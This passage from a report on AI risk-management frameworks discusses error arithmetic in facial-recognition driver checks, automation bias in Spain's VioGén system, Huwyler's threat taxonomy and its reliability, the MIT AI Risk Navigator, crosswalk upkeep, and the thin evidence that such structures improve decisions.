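| 6. Social harm | One group loses work more often than others | Compare dismissal rates and investigate gaps | Regulator |

Requiring two failures looks like a safeguard, but it can make inequality worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software fails to recognise 1% of genuine drivers in one group and 5% in another. If each check were independent, the chance of two failures in a row would be:

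- First group: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%
- Second group: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

If the two checks are independent, a fivefold gap in errors becomes a 25-fold gap in dismissals. They probably aren't, because software that has trouble with a person's face once is likely to have trouble again. If a driver in the second group who fails one check has a 50% chance of failing the next, that group's dismissal rate rises to 2.5%. The second check then protects the group far less than a designer who assumed independence would expect.

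Where a control sits in the chain affects what it can prevent. Better recognition at step 1 would help every company that uses the software, but not a driver the camera misses because of bad lighting. A review at step 3 could catch both errors, but only at Uber. Only the comparison at step 6 would show whether the earlier controls were working equally well for everyone.

A control can also be in place but fail in practice. Golpayegani and colleagues describe VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates how likely a victim of domestic violence is to be assaulted again by the same person. Police use the score in deciding whether to protect the victim. The score depends on a questionnaire, and unclear questions or bad timing could make it too low, so police officers had the power to raise it. But an external audit found that in most cases they trusted the system despite warning signs.

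Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, had weakened the officers' power to raise a score, even though a diagram would show that power as a barrier between a bad score and an unprotected victim. The reviewer at step 3 of the Uber chain could make the same mistake. An assessor should therefore record both whether a review exists and how often reviewers overrule the system, and should test reviewers with cases where the system is known to be wrong.

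### Loss mapping

Loss mapping follows the chain to a different end, the cost to the organisation using the AI. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorts AI threats into nine domains:

- misuse
- poisoning
- privacy
- adversarial attacks
- biases
- unreliable outputs
- drift, meaning that a model gets worse as the world changes
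- supply chain
- theft of intellectual property

The domains contain 53 sub-threats and connect to five kinds of business loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputational. A privacy failure, for example, leads mainly to losses of confidentiality and to legal costs such as fines.

A firm turns a threat into a specific scenario, such as an outsider sending hostile instructions to its chatbot. It then estimates how often this might happen and what each incident could cost. A computer simulates many possible years by drawing a number of incidents and a cost for each. The firm's board can then compare the price of better controls with the reserve needed to cover losses in 95% of the simulated years. This is useful because engineers and directors often describe the same threat in terms the other group can't use.

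Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 reports from the AI Incident Database and classified all of them. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply chain problems for seven, and the other six domains accounted for the remaining nine.

Full coverage shows that every incident fit a category, but not that the categories are reliable. A taxonomy with a single catch-all category would also cover every incident. Reliability depends on whether different people choose the same category for the same incident, and Huwyler reports no test of this. Two people who assigned labels at random in the proportions above would agree on about 45% of incidents, mainly because misuse is so common.

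Some of the categories look easy to confuse. "Tainted open-source models" is a kind of poisoning, and "compromised pre-trained model" is a supply chain threat, but either label would fit if a firm downloads a free model that someone has tampered with. Coders could report 100% coverage even if they disagreed about every such case.

The paper is also inconsistent about its sample. The methods section dates the incidents to 2019–2025 and lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common, while the results section dates them to May–November 2025 and ranks misuse first. The difference matters to a firm using the counts to estimate how often each threat occurs. Huwyler notes that the counts may understate bias and drift because companies often don't disclose such failures.

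A larger limitation is that the map includes harm to outsiders only when it costs the company money, through a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers. Suppose each wrongly dismissed driver loses $20,000 in income, and one in 50 wins a claim that costs the company $30,000. The company's expected loss is $600 per driver. If a review could prevent each wrongful dismissal for $1,000, the company would lose $400 per driver by paying for it, even though it would spare each driver a $20,000 loss.

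Huwyler recognises that the AI Act judges severity by harm to society, which differs from a firm's own exposure. The difference could be large for many kinds of AI risk. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, the experts MIT surveyed gave developers, regulators and standards bodies the main responsibility for reducing risks, but expected the public to bear most of the consequences. A firm could add a column for losses to other people, but would still have to decide how much weight to give those losses.

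### The AI Risk Navigator

The MIT AI Risk Navigator, which opened in April 2026, uses the Domain Taxonomy to connect whole datasets rather than the steps in one case. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) explain in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* that the MIT datasets had been hard to use together because each had its own web page. The Navigator's page on false or misleading information, for example, shows risks from the literature, reported incidents and governance documents on that subject together.

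Michaels and colleagues describe these pages as "co-location rather than synthesis". The pages put related material side by side, and readers must work out the connections themselves. A page could show the Uber case next to a law on facial recognition, but not whether the law would have prevented the dismissals. Each incident also appears under only one domain.

Mitigations are the least connected part of these structures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* describes a database of 831 measures from 13 frameworks. When the Navigator opened, a systematic mapping from risks to these measures was only planned. The initiative advises users to keep measures separate from evidence that the measures work.

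The clearest result so far from combining the datasets is a difference between the risks that governance documents discuss and those that incident reports describe. Fraud and targeted manipulation form the largest subdomain in the tracker's older data, but they are not among the five subdomains covered by the most governance documents. Lack of robustness, however, is prominent in both datasets.

Part of this difference could come from the scope of the governance dataset, so it doesn't necessarily mean that lawmakers have neglected AI fraud. The dataset includes only documents that directly address AI, so it would leave out general fraud laws that apply whatever tools a criminal uses. Most of the documents are also from the United States.

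The ratings have problems too. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used one model to rate more than 950 documents. Governance failure was one of the most covered subdomains in the results, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model didn't interpret this category reliably enough for that finding to be trusted. The model may have confused documents about governance with documents about governance failure. Linking the datasets would carry any such mistake into every comparison using the category.

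### The work of keeping them current

A crosswalk needs checking whenever either taxonomy changes. For example, OWASP has since moved overreliance into its entry on misinformation, so a link to the old category no longer leads to current guidance. The number of crosswalks also grows quickly as taxonomies are added. Directly connecting every pair of the MIT repository's 74 source taxonomies would take 74 × 73 ÷ 2 = 2,701 tables. Mapping each one to a shared taxonomy would take only 74, but every translation would then pass through a category in the shared taxonomy and lose information, as the hallucination example shows.

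Ontologies need people who understand both the subject and the software. Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven versions of the AI Act between 2021 and 2024, while the related international standards were also changing. The general concepts hardly changed, but the specific terms did, so the team moved those terms into VAIR and kept AIRO small. More amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026. Because the ontologies became part of DPV, its community can help maintain them.

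Pathway models are easy to start but hard to keep accurate. The Uber chain would have to be revised if the company changed the software, the appeals process or the two-failures rule, and a company with 50 AI systems might need hundreds of chains. Loss maps need new estimates of frequency and cost as attackers, laws and products change. The Navigator depends on every dataset it joins, and Michaels and colleagues planned to increase the number of datasets from four to seven.

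For most organisations, a full chain is probably worth the effort only for systems that could seriously harm someone. A crosswalk or shared taxonomy is enough to find guidance on the rest.

### Evidence about decisions

The evidence that people use these structures is stronger than the evidence that they make better decisions with them. Golpayegani and colleagues examined 63 works citing AIRO and found that 22 reused the ontology and 36 mentioned it as related work. Researchers at IBM and Nokia Bell Labs are among those who have built on the team's work. But the team tested the ontologies on one invented case and two past incidents, not in an organisation that was making a decision.

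*Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation* (Golpayegani, 2025) includes a survey about AI Cards, which use the ontology to summarise a system and its risks. Participants rated how useful and easy to use the cards were. Those ratings can show whether people would accept the cards, but not whether the cards would help them choose a better control.

Bagehorn and colleagues report that many of IBM's business customers have used the AI Risk Atlas to think about their systems. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, the governance company Credo AI says it used the repository and the mitigation taxonomy to build a framework connecting more than 100 regulations with over 80 risk scenarios and 100 controls. Like the earlier evidence, neither of these industry accounts compares the resulting decisions with those people would have made using a simple list.

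Other projects start from real incidents. *RiskLens* (2026) uses structured descriptions of products and past incidents to suggest cases that may be relevant to a new product. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) adds four categories and nine subcategories to an existing taxonomy of mitigations, based on incidents in the news. Both give decision-makers evidence from real incidents, though a company's response to an incident may have been ineffective.

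Better links between technical causes and social harms may not change much if companies don't act on incident reports. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that incompatible databases make it hard to connect harms with model features, deployment decisions or failed mitigations. It also cites research showing that only a small fraction of reported incidents lead to a visible response. Poor data could be one reason, but so could cost, weak legal duties or a lack of public pressure.

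A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give several teams the same description of a system like Uber's, give half of them a flat list and the rest a pathway model, and compare how many serious harms each team found, where it placed its controls and how long it took. Golpayegani and colleagues, Bagehorn and colleagues, Chin, and Huwyler report no such comparison. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is running what it describes as the first field-wide study of how people use incident data.
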